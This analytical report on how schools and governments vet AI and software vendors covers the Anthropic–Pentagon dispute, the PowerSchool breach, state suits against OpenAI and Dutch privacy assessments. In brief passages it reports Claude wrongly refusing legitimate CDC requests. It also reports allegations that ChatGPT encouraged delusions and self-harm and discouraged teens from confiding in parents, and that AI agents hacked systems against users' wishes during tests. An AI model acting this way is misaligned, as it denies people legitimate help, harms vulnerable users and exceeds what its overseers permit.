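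Everyday feedback from buyers may also lead a vendor to loosen its safeguards if it judges them by complaints, because buyers notice an overcautious product more easily than a dangerous one. Suppose the algebra tutor answers 100,000 messages a year and wrongly refuses 1% of them. That makes 1,000 wrong refusals, and some of the annoyed pupils will complain to a teacher. If the tutor also gives five dangerous replies, perhaps one adult will hear about them.

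Complaints that a model refuses too much are sometimes justified. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous germs that a school chatbot should probably refuse to discuss.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about a much more serious limit. Most of the facts below are undisputed and come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Its terms were already less restrictive than those for commercial customers. That autumn the Pentagon demanded that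 Anthropic allow "all lawful uses".

Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in surveillance. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

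In February 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" and set a deadline. When Anthropic held out, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

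Hegseth was right about the other vendors. On 1 May, DefenseScoop (2026) reported that eight American technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had signed agreements to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". A New York Times report carried by the Miami Herald described this as the standard Anthropic had resisted.

OpenAI argued that its own deal was safer than Anthropic's. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* points out that Altman's commitment to "human responsibility for the use of force" stopped short of Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons and was close to existing Pentagon policy. In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he wasn't a neutral judge, since Anthropic had just lost the business.

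The Pentagon's side also has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, objects to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses. A Pentagon official also said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the military to call them in real time for an exception to a restriction, which a commander could reasonably find unacceptable. However, the two restrictions were promises in a contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them because it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once it was in use.

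The courts have split. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. It blocked the ban across federal agencies and the order to contractors, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld Anthropic's exclusion from military contracts, ruling 2–1 on a parallel designation under a different law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote in late November that the court would probably agree to do so.

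Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. That is a litigant's figure, but it is far more than the $200 million agreement, so most of the damage must have come from losing other customers, which an ordinary buyer has no power to cause. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued a government unhappy with the model could simply not buy it.

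Even the Pentagon had switching costs, and Trump's order gave it six months to phase out Claude. The District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in April, weeks after the ban.

The dispute shows that powerful buyers may not make AI safer for everyone. The Pentagon had more expertise and money than any school, and it used them to press for fewer restrictions. Ordinary bargaining removed most of the restrictions. Anthropic kept the last two by accepting the loss of a very large customer, and its rivals took the work.

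Schools and clinics largely escaped the effects, because the Pentagon used separate models, called Claude Gov, under a separate usage policy. The restrictions that Anthropic dropped for the military still applied to commercial customers. A developer that can set different terms for different buyers can prevent a powerful buyer's demands from weakening everyone else's protections, but it can also limit the improvements a careful buyer wins to that buyer.

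## Whether vendors can be held to their answers

A buyer whose departure wouldn't worry a vendor may still be able to make a false answer expensive. If the tutoring company falsely writes that it tests its chatbot every month, the district could sue for breach of contract, or the state's attorney general could sue for deceiving customers. A vendor that expects to pay for false answers has a reason to give true ones, which would help with premise 2. It might even decide that running the tests is cheaper than risking a lawsuit.

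### Turning an answer into a promise

A completed questionnaire often has less legal force than the buyer assumes. Many software contracts include an "entire agreement" clause, under which the signed contract replaces whatever the parties told each other beforehand. The clause can stop the buyer from relying on the questionnaire, the sales demonstration or the trust center. The buyer can keep the questionnaire answers binding by adding a sentence that attaches them to the contract and has the vendor promise that they are true.

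The value of that promise then depends on four kinds of contract term:

- **A warranty** is a promise that something is true or will stay true. If it turns out to be false, the vendor has broken the contract even if the salesperson believed it, so the district doesn't have to prove a lie.
- **An audit right** lets the buyer inspect the vendor's systems or records. Without one, the district may learn that a warranty was false only when something goes wrong.
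- **An indemnity** is a promise to cover the buyer's costs if somebody else sues, such as the parents of a pupil whose records leaked.
- **A liability cap** limits what the vendor has to pay, often to one year's fees.

These terms are less useful to a small buyer than they sound. A court normally awards damages for loss, and if no pupil came to harm, a district would struggle to put a price on tests that never took place. A fixed refund avoids that problem. Audit rights are common in education. The national template behind many states' student data agreements lets a district audit a vendor once a year. But a district with two IT staff can't inspect a software company, and many vendors would offer the SOC 2 report instead. The district would get more use from a narrower right, such as the right to receive the vendor's latest test results within a week of asking.

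The cap on what buyers can recover matters most. The vendor in the earlier example had 1,000 buyers paying $20,000 a year each and saved $1.9 million a year by doing only the paperwork. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a breach or leak exposes its false answers, and that a fifth of the buyers then recover the maximum. With a cap of one year's fees, the expected cost is 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × $20,000 = $200,000 a year, far less than the vendor saves.

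If the cap were ten times higher and the buyers' losses were that large, the expected cost would be $2 million a year and honesty would be slightly cheaper. But the vendor would then owe 200 buyers $40 million at once, twice its annual revenue, and would probably go bankrupt before paying. A large cap therefore has little effect unless the contract also requires insurance.

### What AI contracts offer

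There is little good evidence on the contract terms that small buyers of AI get. TermScout, which sells contract analysis, reported in 2025 that 88% of the AI vendors it had studied capped their own liability, while only 38% capped the customer's. Only 17% promised to comply with all applicable laws. TermScout gains when buyers worry about their contracts, but its figures are counts of published terms and fairly easy to check.

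OpenAI's business terms from late 2023 are typical. The company warranted that its service would match its documentation, but not that the service's answers would be accurate. It offered to indemnify customers against claims that the service infringed someone's intellectual property, which doesn't help a school whose pupil got dangerous advice. It capped its liability at twelve months' fees.

A cap like that also limits what the tutoring company can recover. If it pays a developer $60,000 a year and a fault in the model harms pupils in several districts, each district can claim against the tutoring company, but the tutoring company can claim at most $60,000 from the developer. The developer, which is best able to fix the fault, bears the least of the cost.

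Large buyers don't always do better. Haimson (2026), in *In which NYC Department of Education proves once again it has little*, objects to a privacy agreement between New York City's schools, the largest district in the country, and PowerSchool, a school records company. Haimson says the company promised to follow privacy laws only where it considered this "commercially reasonable". Haimson campaigns for student privacy and reads the clause as harshly as possible, but a careful lawyer for the city would still have removed it.

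### Laws against deception

Every US state also has a law against deceptive trade practices, which its attorney general can enforce. The Texas Attorney General's *Plaintiff's Original Petition* in that state's case against PowerSchool explains how the Texas version works. It differs from contract law in ways that suit a buyer without experts:

- A statement is deceptive if it could deceive "an ignorant, unthinking, or credulous person". A vendor can't defend itself by arguing that a competent IT department would have seen through it.
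- The state doesn't have to show that anybody lost money.
- Statements on a website or in a speech count, even if they never reach a contract.
- Keeping quiet about a known fault in order to win a sale can also be deceptive.

A liability cap in a school's contract doesn't limit the penalties a state can seek, because the state didn't sign the contract. But a district can't bring such a case itself. It can complain to the attorney general, who has to choose a few cases from many. States can pursue small vendors too, as Texas did with Pieces over its claims about its hallucination rate.

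### What PowerSchool promised

PowerSchool is the best test so far of whether vendors can be held to their answers. The data it lost had nothing to do with AI, but schools had vetted the company the way they now vet AI vendors. About 18,000 schools and districts used its products, which hold data including enrolment records, grades and medical notes. The company said its customers included 90 of the 100 largest US districts.

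The company had good paperwork, including an ISO 27001 certificate and a signed national Student Privacy Pledge. It also signed standard data privacy agreements with schools, in which Texas says it promised to encrypt stored data, control who could log in and manage remote access. In August 2023 its chief executive spoke at a White House event about "relentless investment" in security. Soon afterwards the company said it would publish a roadmap for building security into its products, but Texas says it still hadn't two years later.

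PowerSchool used the certificate as a selling point. In its own security report, it advised schools with few resources to favour vendors with a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate, "such as PowerSchool". The Texas Attorney General argues, as part of the case against the company, that schools rely on such statements when they choose a vendor.

### The break-in

PowerSchool's staff and contractors could use its support portal, PowerSource, to get into schools' systems and fix problems. The portal didn't require multi-factor authentication, so an attacker with a support contractor's stolen password could log in with the contractor's administrative access.

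Texas alleges that Matthew Lane, a teenager, first got in this way in September 2024. That month PowerSchool published a blog post advising schools to use multi-factor authentication and give fewer people administrative access. Between 19 and 23 December, Lane used the same login from a rented server in Ukraine and copied two files, one on students and one on teachers. The files contained about 150 types of information, including Social Security numbers, allergies, grades and children's bus stops.

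PowerSchool learned of the breach only when the attacker demanded money. It paid, and in January 2025 it told schools, based on a video from the attackers, that they had deleted the data. Dallas's school district in turn told parents that "all downloaded data has been destroyed". In May criminals began threatening schools in Canada, North Carolina, Oregon and elsewhere with samples of the same data. According to Global News, the attacker pleaded guilty and received a four-year prison sentence in October 2025.

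PowerSchool gave its customers at least one false answer after the breach as well, though it may have believed the video. Districts had no way to check the answer, and they probably sounded more certain to parents than PowerSchool had reason to be.

### How many people lost data

Published counts differ by tens of millions, mostly because they measure different groups.

| Count | Who it covers | Where it comes from |
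|---|---|---|
| 62 million students, 9.5 million teachers | Everyone in the stolen files | The attacker's claim |
| Over 60 million students, 10 million teachers | The same people, in round numbers | Texas's petition |
| Over 5.2 million people | More than 50 schools and boards in Ontario and Alberta | Torkin Manes' *New Privacy Pressure on Schools after Joint Investigation* |
| Over 2.77 million students and alumni, 35,000 staff | At least 87 boards across Canada | A Global News count in Academica's *Canada Privacy Commissioner discontinues investigation, will monitor PowerSchool* |
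| 881,249 | Texans | PowerSchool's report to the state in May 2025, up from 790,362 in January |
| 836,940 | Dallas's school district alone | The attacker's data, as reported in the press |

The national figure of 2.77 million victims is too low, because the figure for Ontario and Alberta alone is higher. The national figure was a minimum, which journalists seem to have compiled partly from what boards had announced by then. The Ontario and Alberta figure came later, after formal investigations.

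The Texas figures are harder to reconcile. If Dallas accounts for 836,940 of the 881,249 Texans, only about 44,000 people in the rest of the state lost data. That is hard to believe, because PowerSchool told Texas that the breach had affected 71% of its 1,750 schools there. The most likely explanation is that PowerSchool counted only people whose data met the state's legal definition of sensitive information, while the attacker counted every record.

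The Dallas figure also suggests that schools kept records long after pupils left. The district has about 140,000 pupils, so most of those records must have belonged to former pupils. Schools need to keep some records, such as final grades, for many years, but they have much less reason to keep records of former pupils' allergies. Texas lists keeping unnecessary data among PowerSchool's failures.

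### What regulators found about the schools

In Canada, provincial privacy laws make schools responsible for pupils' data even when a company holds it, so regulators investigated the buyers. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario examined 20 school boards and the province's education ministry. The Alberta Information and Privacy Commissioner's *Investigation into the PowerSchool Breach* (2025) covers 33 bodies, including the Calgary Board of Education and charter schools.

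The two offices coordinated their work and published their main shared findings in the Alberta Information and Privacy Commissioner's *Ontario and Alberta privacy commissioners release investigation findings into PowerSchool breach* (2025). Some or all of the schools and boards:

- had left privacy and security terms out of their contracts with PowerSchool
- had no effective way of checking that the company kept to the terms they did have, including on multi-factor authentication
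- had let PowerSchool's support staff keep remote access to their records for longer than a repair needed
- lacked adequate plans for responding to a breach

Ontario's commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, wrote that institutions may outsource work but "cannot outsource their accountability" (quoted in CP24, 2025). The Newfoundland and Labrador Information and Privacy Commissioner's *Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner releases Report P-2026-001* (2026) likewise treats the province's education department as responsible for the data.

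Better contract terms alone would probably not have prevented the theft. Texas schools lost data despite an agreement with promises about encryption and logins, because the same portal served customers with strong contracts and customers with weak ones. The remote access finding is more useful because schools could limit that access themselves, without the vendor's agreement or any security expertise. Such limits may help explain why 29% of PowerSchool's Texas schools were unaffected, though nobody seems to have published a comparison.

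The commissioners told schools to renegotiate their contracts where necessary and to monitor the vendor, and they asked their governments to strengthen the schools' bargaining power. An instruction from a regulator can help a small buyer negotiate, because a salesperson will find a regulator's requirement harder to dismiss than a buyer's preference. It can also produce only the appearance of oversight, if a board adds the clause and never checks whether PowerSchool is following it.

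### What happened to PowerSchool

In July 2025 the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2025) agreed to drop the complaints about PowerSchool's safeguards once the company signed a letter of commitment. The commissioner could open a new complaint if PowerSchool hadn't met its commitments by 31 March 2026. According to the law firm Deeth Williams Wall, the commitments included better tools for detecting intruders and a review of who has access to what. The firm adds that the commissioner's office acknowledged that PowerSchool had contained the breach, notified people and offered them credit protection.

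PowerSchool also had to renew its ISO 27001 certificate and commission an independent security assessment. The certificate is an odd remedy, since the company had one when the attacker got in. The assessment is more promising. Global News reports that PowerSchool has to tell the commissioner which of the assessor's recommendations it will follow and when, and explain why it rejects any others. The commissioner then reviews the answers. A school that receives a SOC 2 report has no such power. As with SOC 2, though, the vendor chooses and presumably pays the assessor. There seems to be no public account of what the assessor found or whether the commissioner was satisfied.

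Texas sued PowerSchool in September 2025, alleging that it kept the data in two unencrypted databases, gave contractors too much access, and failed to notice a login from Ukraine. Four of its counts are for deception and one is for failing to protect personal information. No result appears to have been announced.

The potential penalties in the suit depend on how a court counts violations. Texas's identity theft law sets a penalty of $2,000 to $50,000 for each one. If each of the 881,249 Texans counts as a violation, the minimum is $1.76 billion, nearly a third of the $5.6 billion that the investment firm Bain Capital paid for PowerSchool in 2024. Texas's fallback is to count the 1,242 schools that lost data, which would bring the total to between about $2.5 million and $62 million, an amount a company of that size could absorb. The deception claims could add as much as $10,000 per violation.

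Families and school districts have also sued. Haimson reports that more than fifty class actions are now a single case, which was still pending in November 2026. The plaintiffs allege that Bain had PowerSchool lay off 5% of its American staff and move security work to cheaper contractors abroad. Families usually aren't parties to the school's contract, so its liability cap is less likely to limit their claims. PowerSchool also recently agreed to pay $17.25 million, but that shouldn't count as a cost of the breach because it settles a separate case about its Naviance college-planning product sharing students' data for marketing.

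As far as anyone can tell, most customers stayed with PowerSchool. Several New York districts and charter schools are suing, but New York City's education department isn't, and it has paid the company $4.4 million since the breach became public. In late October 2026 the city's education panel voted 15 to 6 to extend a PowerSchool contract for reporting staff absences. All five parent-elected members voted against it. The department argued that the company's legal troubles were either resolved or still pending, and that its work for the city had been satisfactory. The department's security office saw no major concern.

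The department's decision has some merit, since the absence system isn't the product that leaked and replacing it would have cost money. But a vendor could reasonably conclude that it would lose few contracts after a breach of tens of millions of children's records. Haimson cites North Carolina as having dropped the company, but the state had already chosen a competitor, Infinite Campus, before the breach.

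### Whether PowerSchool changed, and why

PowerSchool's security has probably improved, though most of the evidence comes from the company itself. In January 2025 it said it had shut off the stolen login, reset every password on the support portal and tightened access to it. It took those steps within weeks, before any regulator had acted and before customers had had time to leave, so the breach itself was the most likely cause. PowerSchool had just paid a ransom and didn't need a customer's questionnaire to learn how the attacker got in.

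The commitments in Canada came later and go further, and regulators are their obvious cause. Without the threat of a new complaint, PowerSchool might not have been so quick to commission an outside assessment with a deadline. Fear of losing in court may also have contributed, since a company facing fifty class actions wants to show a judge that it has improved.

Customers' vetting seems to have contributed least. Before the breach, schools had asked for and received a certificate, a pledge and a signed agreement. If Texas is right, the agreements named the practices that failed, so premise 1 held but premise 2 didn't. The missing step was testing the answers. A school could have asked PowerSchool's support desk whether contractors needed a second proof of identity to log in, and asked to watch one do so on a video call. None of the 18,000 customers is publicly known to have done this.

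Customers made some difference, but the large changes came after the harm. Schools' complaints and lawsuits helped keep regulators interested, and questionnaires may have led PowerSchool to fix other weaknesses that nobody outside the company has seen.

### When the claim is about a chatbot

An investigator can check whether PowerSchool encrypted a database, but it is much less clear what would prove that a chatbot isn't "safe". Courts will now probably have to decide.

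On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The states share lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, was the first such suit. Texas sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in late October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

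The eight states suing OpenAI mainly allege that it claimed its products were safe when they weren't (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also allege that ChatGPT encourages delusions, gives dangerous medical advice, and assists with or fails to discourage suicide and violence. They object to OpenAI's collection of children's data as well. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal matters with their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

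OpenAI replies that it has built protections for teenagers against content about self-harm, violence and eating disorders. It says ChatGPT is meant for people aged 13 and over, under-18s need a parent's permission, and outside experts review how the model behaves. It wants rules for the whole industry rather than one company.

Deception law clearly applies to AI companies. EPIC, an American privacy group that supports Florida's suit, argues that no law has an exemption for AI, and the Pieces settlement suggests that this is right for specific numbers. The harder question is how specific a claim has to be. Courts often treat vague boasts such as "world-class" as sales talk that nobody relies on. The states point to statements at several levels:

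| What OpenAI is accused of claiming | How a court could test it |
|---|---|
| The app suits users aged 12 or 13 and over | Compare what the chatbot tells children of that age with the standards for the rating |
| It would devote more of its computing power to safety research | Look at the company's records of how it used its computers |
| Its products are trustworthy and reliable | Hard to test without agreeing on an acceptable failure rate |

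The claim is about the developer's own safety work, which is close to layer 4, and computing records could settle it. No school would think to ask about it or be able to check the answer, but a state can demand the documents.

Beyond their claims about chatbots, the states also warn in their complaints about AI agents that commit computer crimes against their users' wishes. They cite OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. In August the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced an inquiry into hacking that resulted from OpenAI's tests, under the state's deceptive practices law. A coalition of states had demanded that the company stop those tests until it could show they were under control.

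All of this could change OpenAI's conduct as well as its wording. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. In a recent precedent, Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. It then pressed its competitors to adopt similar measures. But states had sued Meta in 2023, so the settlement took almost three years.

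The suits will help schools less directly. They mostly concern what OpenAI told parents and the public about ChatGPT, while the algebra tutor uses OpenAI's model under another company's name. If the tutoring company advertises its chatbot as safe for children, its state could sue it over that claim. But an attorney general who can bring only a few cases may well prefer to sue a company with hundreds of millions of users.

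Vendors can also reduce their risk under deception law by claiming less. A tutoring company worried about being sued can delete "safe for children" from its website in a minute, while testing the chatbot properly takes months. Questionnaires make this harder, because a district can ask the company how the chatbot replies to a suicidal pupil. If the company knows the replies are bad and leaves the answer blank to get the sale, that omission could also count as deception under Texas law.

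## Vetting by a shared expert body

A school that asked to watch a PowerSchool contractor log in would have borne the whole cost of a check that protected thousands of others, so each school had reason to leave the job to another. Buyers can avoid this problem by paying together for a shared expert body, which tests products or negotiates for many buyers at once. The Netherlands has two that publish much of their work. SURF is the IT cooperative of Dutch universities, colleges and research institutes, and SIVON does a similar job for primary and secondary schools.

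### How SURF and SIVON examine a product

Their method grew out of a legal duty under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. An organisation that plans to use personal data in a risky way must first write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a study of how the plan could harm people and how to prevent that harm. Because this duty falls on the school rather than the software company, a primary school that uses Google's office software has to study Google's handling of data, which it cannot do alone.

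The cooperatives do most of that study for everyone:

1. They hire specialists, in the cases below a Dutch consultancy called Privacy Company.
2. The specialists open test accounts, use the product and record what data it collects. They compare this with the contract and the vendor's documentation.
3. They list the risks to users and rate each one.
4. The cooperative takes the list to the vendor and negotiates changes to the contract and the software. SLM, the office that manages the central government's dealings with big software vendors, often negotiates alongside it.
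5. The cooperative publishes the report and advises members whether to use the product, and with which settings.
6. The specialists return later to check whether the vendor kept its promises.

A questionnaire lacks steps 2 and 6. In *New findings verification review Google Workspace Enterprise*, Privacy Company's advisers Nas and Terra (2024) describe creating a new account in a test version of Google's software for schools. Google's advertising settings page then showed them seven screens of survey questions about personalised ads, with more ways to agree than to disagree. Google replied that the questions weren't commercial. A questionnaire probably wouldn't have uncovered this, because nobody would have thought to ask about it.

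### Google Workspace for Education

Google Workspace for Education is a package of email, document and classroom tools that many schools use. In July 2020 Privacy Company finished a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) of it for two Dutch universities and found ten high risks and three low ones.

The main problem was diagnostic data, the records of how each person uses the software. Under the GDPR, a "processor" may use data only for purposes its customer has authorised, while a "controller" decides the purposes itself. Google acted as a controller of this data. It listed 17 purposes and could change them at any time.

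SURF, SIVON and SLM negotiated with Google until February 2021. Nas and Terra (2021), in *Update DPIA report Google Workspace for Education*, credit these talks with useful gains, including a ban on using the data for advertising and a right to audit Google. But the talks fully resolved only two of the ten high risks.

In March the cooperatives asked the Dutch data protection authority for advice. On 31 May it warned schools, and advised the two education ministers, to stop using the product before the new school year began on 21 August unless Google solved the problems. On 8 July, less than six weeks after the warning, the ministers told parliament that Google had agreed to deal with the other eight risks. The two earlier fixes had taken about seven months.

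Under the deal, Google became a processor for the diagnostic data, with three fixed purposes instead of 17. It may use the data to provide, maintain and improve the services a school has subscribed to; to deal with security threats and bugs; and to develop and install updates. "Improve" leaves some room for interpretation, but Google can no longer add purposes on its own. The deal covered both the free and paid versions.

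It also left schools with a good deal of work. Privacy Company's *Google mitigates 8 high privacy risks for Workspace for Education* (2021) ends with a checklist of nearly 40 items for school and university administrators, such as turning off settings in the Chrome browser. The most important was to block YouTube, Maps and other "additional services", for which Google remained a controller with 33 broad commercial purposes. The regulator also insisted that each school write its own DPIA, because the original had studied two universities and said little about children.

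### Whether Google kept its promises

In June 2023, two years after the deal, Privacy Company checked each of Google's promises. *Verification research Google Workspace for Education*, its report, found that Google had made all the agreed improvements. The report left open two risks about staff in other countries seeing Dutch data, and a later study found those acceptable if schools took certain precautions, such as encrypting video calls about illness or religion.

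The fullest public comparison comes from the central government's parallel deal. Nas and Terra (2024), in *Updated verification report Google Workspace Enterprise*, set each promise beside what Google had done. These are some of the less tidy results:

| What Google agreed to | What the testers found by May 2024 |
|---|---|
| A tool that shows administrators the usage data Google collects from users' devices | It exists but shows only the last 24 hours; administrators can request older data |
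| No use of the 17 purposes for Dutch government users | The contract rules them out, but a Google notice still mentioned using the data to recommend other products |
| Permanent access to legal information for users | Not yet; Google promised a change by a confidential date |
| A warning not to put sensitive data in the feedback form | In place |

Nas and Terra still rated every risk green, partly because the contract overrides the notice. But an employee who read only the notice would have been misled. The figure of three purposes is also incomplete, because the government's deal lets Google use diagnostic data as a controller for seven further purposes, including billing, financial forecasts and detecting abuse.

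The testers also found five new practices that had not been part of any negotiation. One was Smart Compose, a machine-learning feature that suggests text as people type. Gmail showed users a prompt to keep it or turn it off, a warning that turning it off would degrade other features, and then a second prompt. Google confirmed that the feature fell under the processor terms. The Dutch testers caught this update because they were still examining the product three years after their first report.

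There is also some evidence from Britain. In *Enforcement action improves privacy for children in education*, Hooper, Atabey and Pothong (2024) repeated their 2022 test, in which data brokers and other outside companies had appeared to have access to pupils' online activity. In 2024 they found the data better protected, which a school's data protection officer attributed to technical changes by Google. The test was small, but the researchers didn't work for the cooperatives or for Google. They thought schools still carried too much of the burden.

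### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that works inside programs such as Word and Outlook and can read a user's documents and email. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365's AI assistant* (2025), people in higher education can use it only if their institution permits it. An institution could therefore keep the product out by taking no action, which no school could do with software its pupils already used every day.

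In December 2024 SURF published a 213-page assessment and advised its members not to use Copilot for now. It offered to withdraw the advice if Microsoft dealt with the four high risks, according to Computable, a Dutch IT magazine. SLM gave government bodies similar advice. According to Microsoft's account of the talks, one of its chief technology officers committed to working on the concerns.

By September 2025 Microsoft had done enough for SURF to soften its advice. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) lists two medium risks and nine low ones. The four that had been high moved like this:

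| Risk | December 2024 | September 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft doesn't make clear what it collects about users | High | Low | Low |
| People who ask for their own data get incomplete answers | High | Low | Low |
| Copilot generates false or incomplete statements about people, and users believe them | High | Medium | Medium |
| Microsoft keeps usage data for 18 months | High | Medium | Medium |

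The low ratings hold only if the institution takes certain precautions, including blocking Copilot's access to Bing. SURF now advised limited use, for carefully chosen tasks. Microsoft had also promised to change the screen to prompt people to check Copilot's answers, but according to PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist*, the details were confidential and Microsoft hadn't yet made the changes.

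SURF planned to look again after six months, and the result came after eight. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) gives Microsoft's account that the advice hadn't changed and public bodies could continue to use Copilot responsibly. Microsoft disputes both remaining risks, arguing that users are supposed to check Copilot's answers and that keeping the data for 18 months is lawful.

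SURF emphasised the remaining risks. *Eerste UT'ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* (Kuipers, 2026) reports that SURF still sees privacy risks, and links to a SURF announcement that they "remain orange despite improvements". SURF's account is compatible with Microsoft's, but a university administrator who read only Microsoft's could miss that both medium ratings were unchanged after eight more months of talks.

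Buyers would have learned even less from certificates. Neowin's *Microsoft 365 Copilot clears AI security audit once again* reports that Copilot passed its ISO 42001 audit in March 2026 with no faults found. Two months later, SURF confirmed the medium ratings. The auditor checked how Microsoft manages AI, while SURF's specialists examined what the product does with people's data.

Institutions have used the advice in different ways. The University of Twente started a pilot for 250 staff in the autumn of 2026. Its security chief pointed to the thorough assessment and argued that it was better to provide a safe option, since many staff already used AI. Rotterdam University of Applied Sciences restricted use of the version of Copilot included in its Microsoft package, which was probably not the paid add-on that SURF had assessed. Its IT director told van Gameren (2026), in *Ik vraag dit voor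 een vriend*, that the university could no longer vouch for Copilot because of changes to its terms and features.

### Expertise, buying volume and the regulator

Without the specialists' list, the negotiators wouldn't have known what to ask Google for, and the regulator would have had to investigate for itself before giving such specific advice. Hooper and colleagues describe the Dutch assessment as fundamental to their own research and to action in other countries.

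Buying volume got the cooperatives a serious hearing, which a single school would be unlikely to get. But that volume can't have earned Google much money, since many schools could use the free version. The threat to leave was also weak, because more than half of Dutch primary schools used the product and their administrators would have had to replace it over the summer after a year of online teaching. When negotiators for all of Dutch education and the central government could rely only on expertise and volume, Google fixed two risks out of ten.

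The regulator's warning probably accounts for most of the rest. Hooper and colleagues attribute the improvements to regulatory and enforcement action, and the timing fits. A Dutch order could also have encouraged regulators in other EU countries, which apply the same law, to act, so Google risked losing far more than its Dutch schools. Still, seven months of talks may have brought Google close to agreeing anyway, and no one can know what it would have done in the summer of 2021 without the warning.

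Two later cases help to separate the causes. In the second, SURF examined Profit, a payroll and staff-records program from the Dutch company AFAS. Dutch IT Channel's *AFAS past HRM-software aan na kritisch privacyonderzoek SURF* reported the result in July 2026.

| | Google Workspace | Microsoft 365 Copilot | AFAS Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risks at first | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Did members already depend on it? | Yes | No, it was an optional extra | Yes |
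| Advice | Stop unless fixed | Don't start yet | Carry on, but tighten agreements |
| Public deadline from the regulator | Yes | None reported | None reported |
| Vendor's response | 2 risks fixed in seven months, then 8 promised in six weeks | All 4 reduced in nine months, 2 of them only to medium | Fixes promised by the end of 2026 |
| Later check | Passed in 2023 | Two medium risks remained in 2026 | Due in early 2027 |

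In the Copilot case, Microsoft made real changes without a public ultimatum. SURF's advice threatened sales that Microsoft hadn't yet made, and members could easily turn the product down. AFAS is much smaller than Google or Microsoft, so Dutch universities probably matter more to it, though so far it has only made promises. The three cases suggest that a regulator matters most when a large vendor's product is already in place, but they can't prove it, and in all of them the vendor knew that privacy law backed the cooperative.

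Members' dependence on a vendor limits what even a cooperative can threaten. Van den Beukel, in *Can universities still free themselves from the grip of Big Tech?*, quotes a law professor's estimate that the University of Amsterdam depends on one American company for almost 90% of its technology. SURF's spokesperson wouldn't give a figure, and thought that if Microsoft were unavailable for a year, universities would find another solution, though with considerable disruption. SURF can credibly advise its members to refuse Copilot, but it would have a much harder time persuading them to give up Microsoft.

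### What a privacy assessment leaves out

DPIAs deal mainly with layer 1, data security and privacy. The Copilot assessment also covered part of layer 2, because of the rule that personal data must be accurate. IBD (2025), the information security service for Dutch municipalities, summarises the argument that people trust what a computer tells them, that the chat format encourages this, and that a line at the bottom saying answers may be wrong isn't enough. This argument concerns the product's design as well as its data, but it applies only to false statements about people, so an AI tutor that explained fractions wrongly would not break any privacy rule.

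The assessment also touched on layer 3, because Copilot's filters for harmful content could distort personal data. Institutions couldn't turn off or adjust these filters, and SURF asked them to report cases where the filters wrongly removed information about people. Testing whether the filters stop Copilot from giving dangerous advice is a separate task that would require sending it dangerous requests. Layer 4, the developer's handling of severe risks, is outside the scope of a DPIA.

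The government buyers tried to go further. SLM's *Memo M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2025) reports that they paused a study, apparently the one on Copilot's effects on fundamental rights, because this kind of AI requires additional evaluation methods. SLM planned to ask the European Commission and national regulators for guidance. Even with specialists and direct contact with Microsoft, a national government didn't think it knew how to finish the study.

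The assessment also didn't cover use by children. SURF assessed only the paid education licence, which was for adults, so a Dutch secondary school couldn't use the result to decide whether a chatbot is safe for twelve-year-olds.

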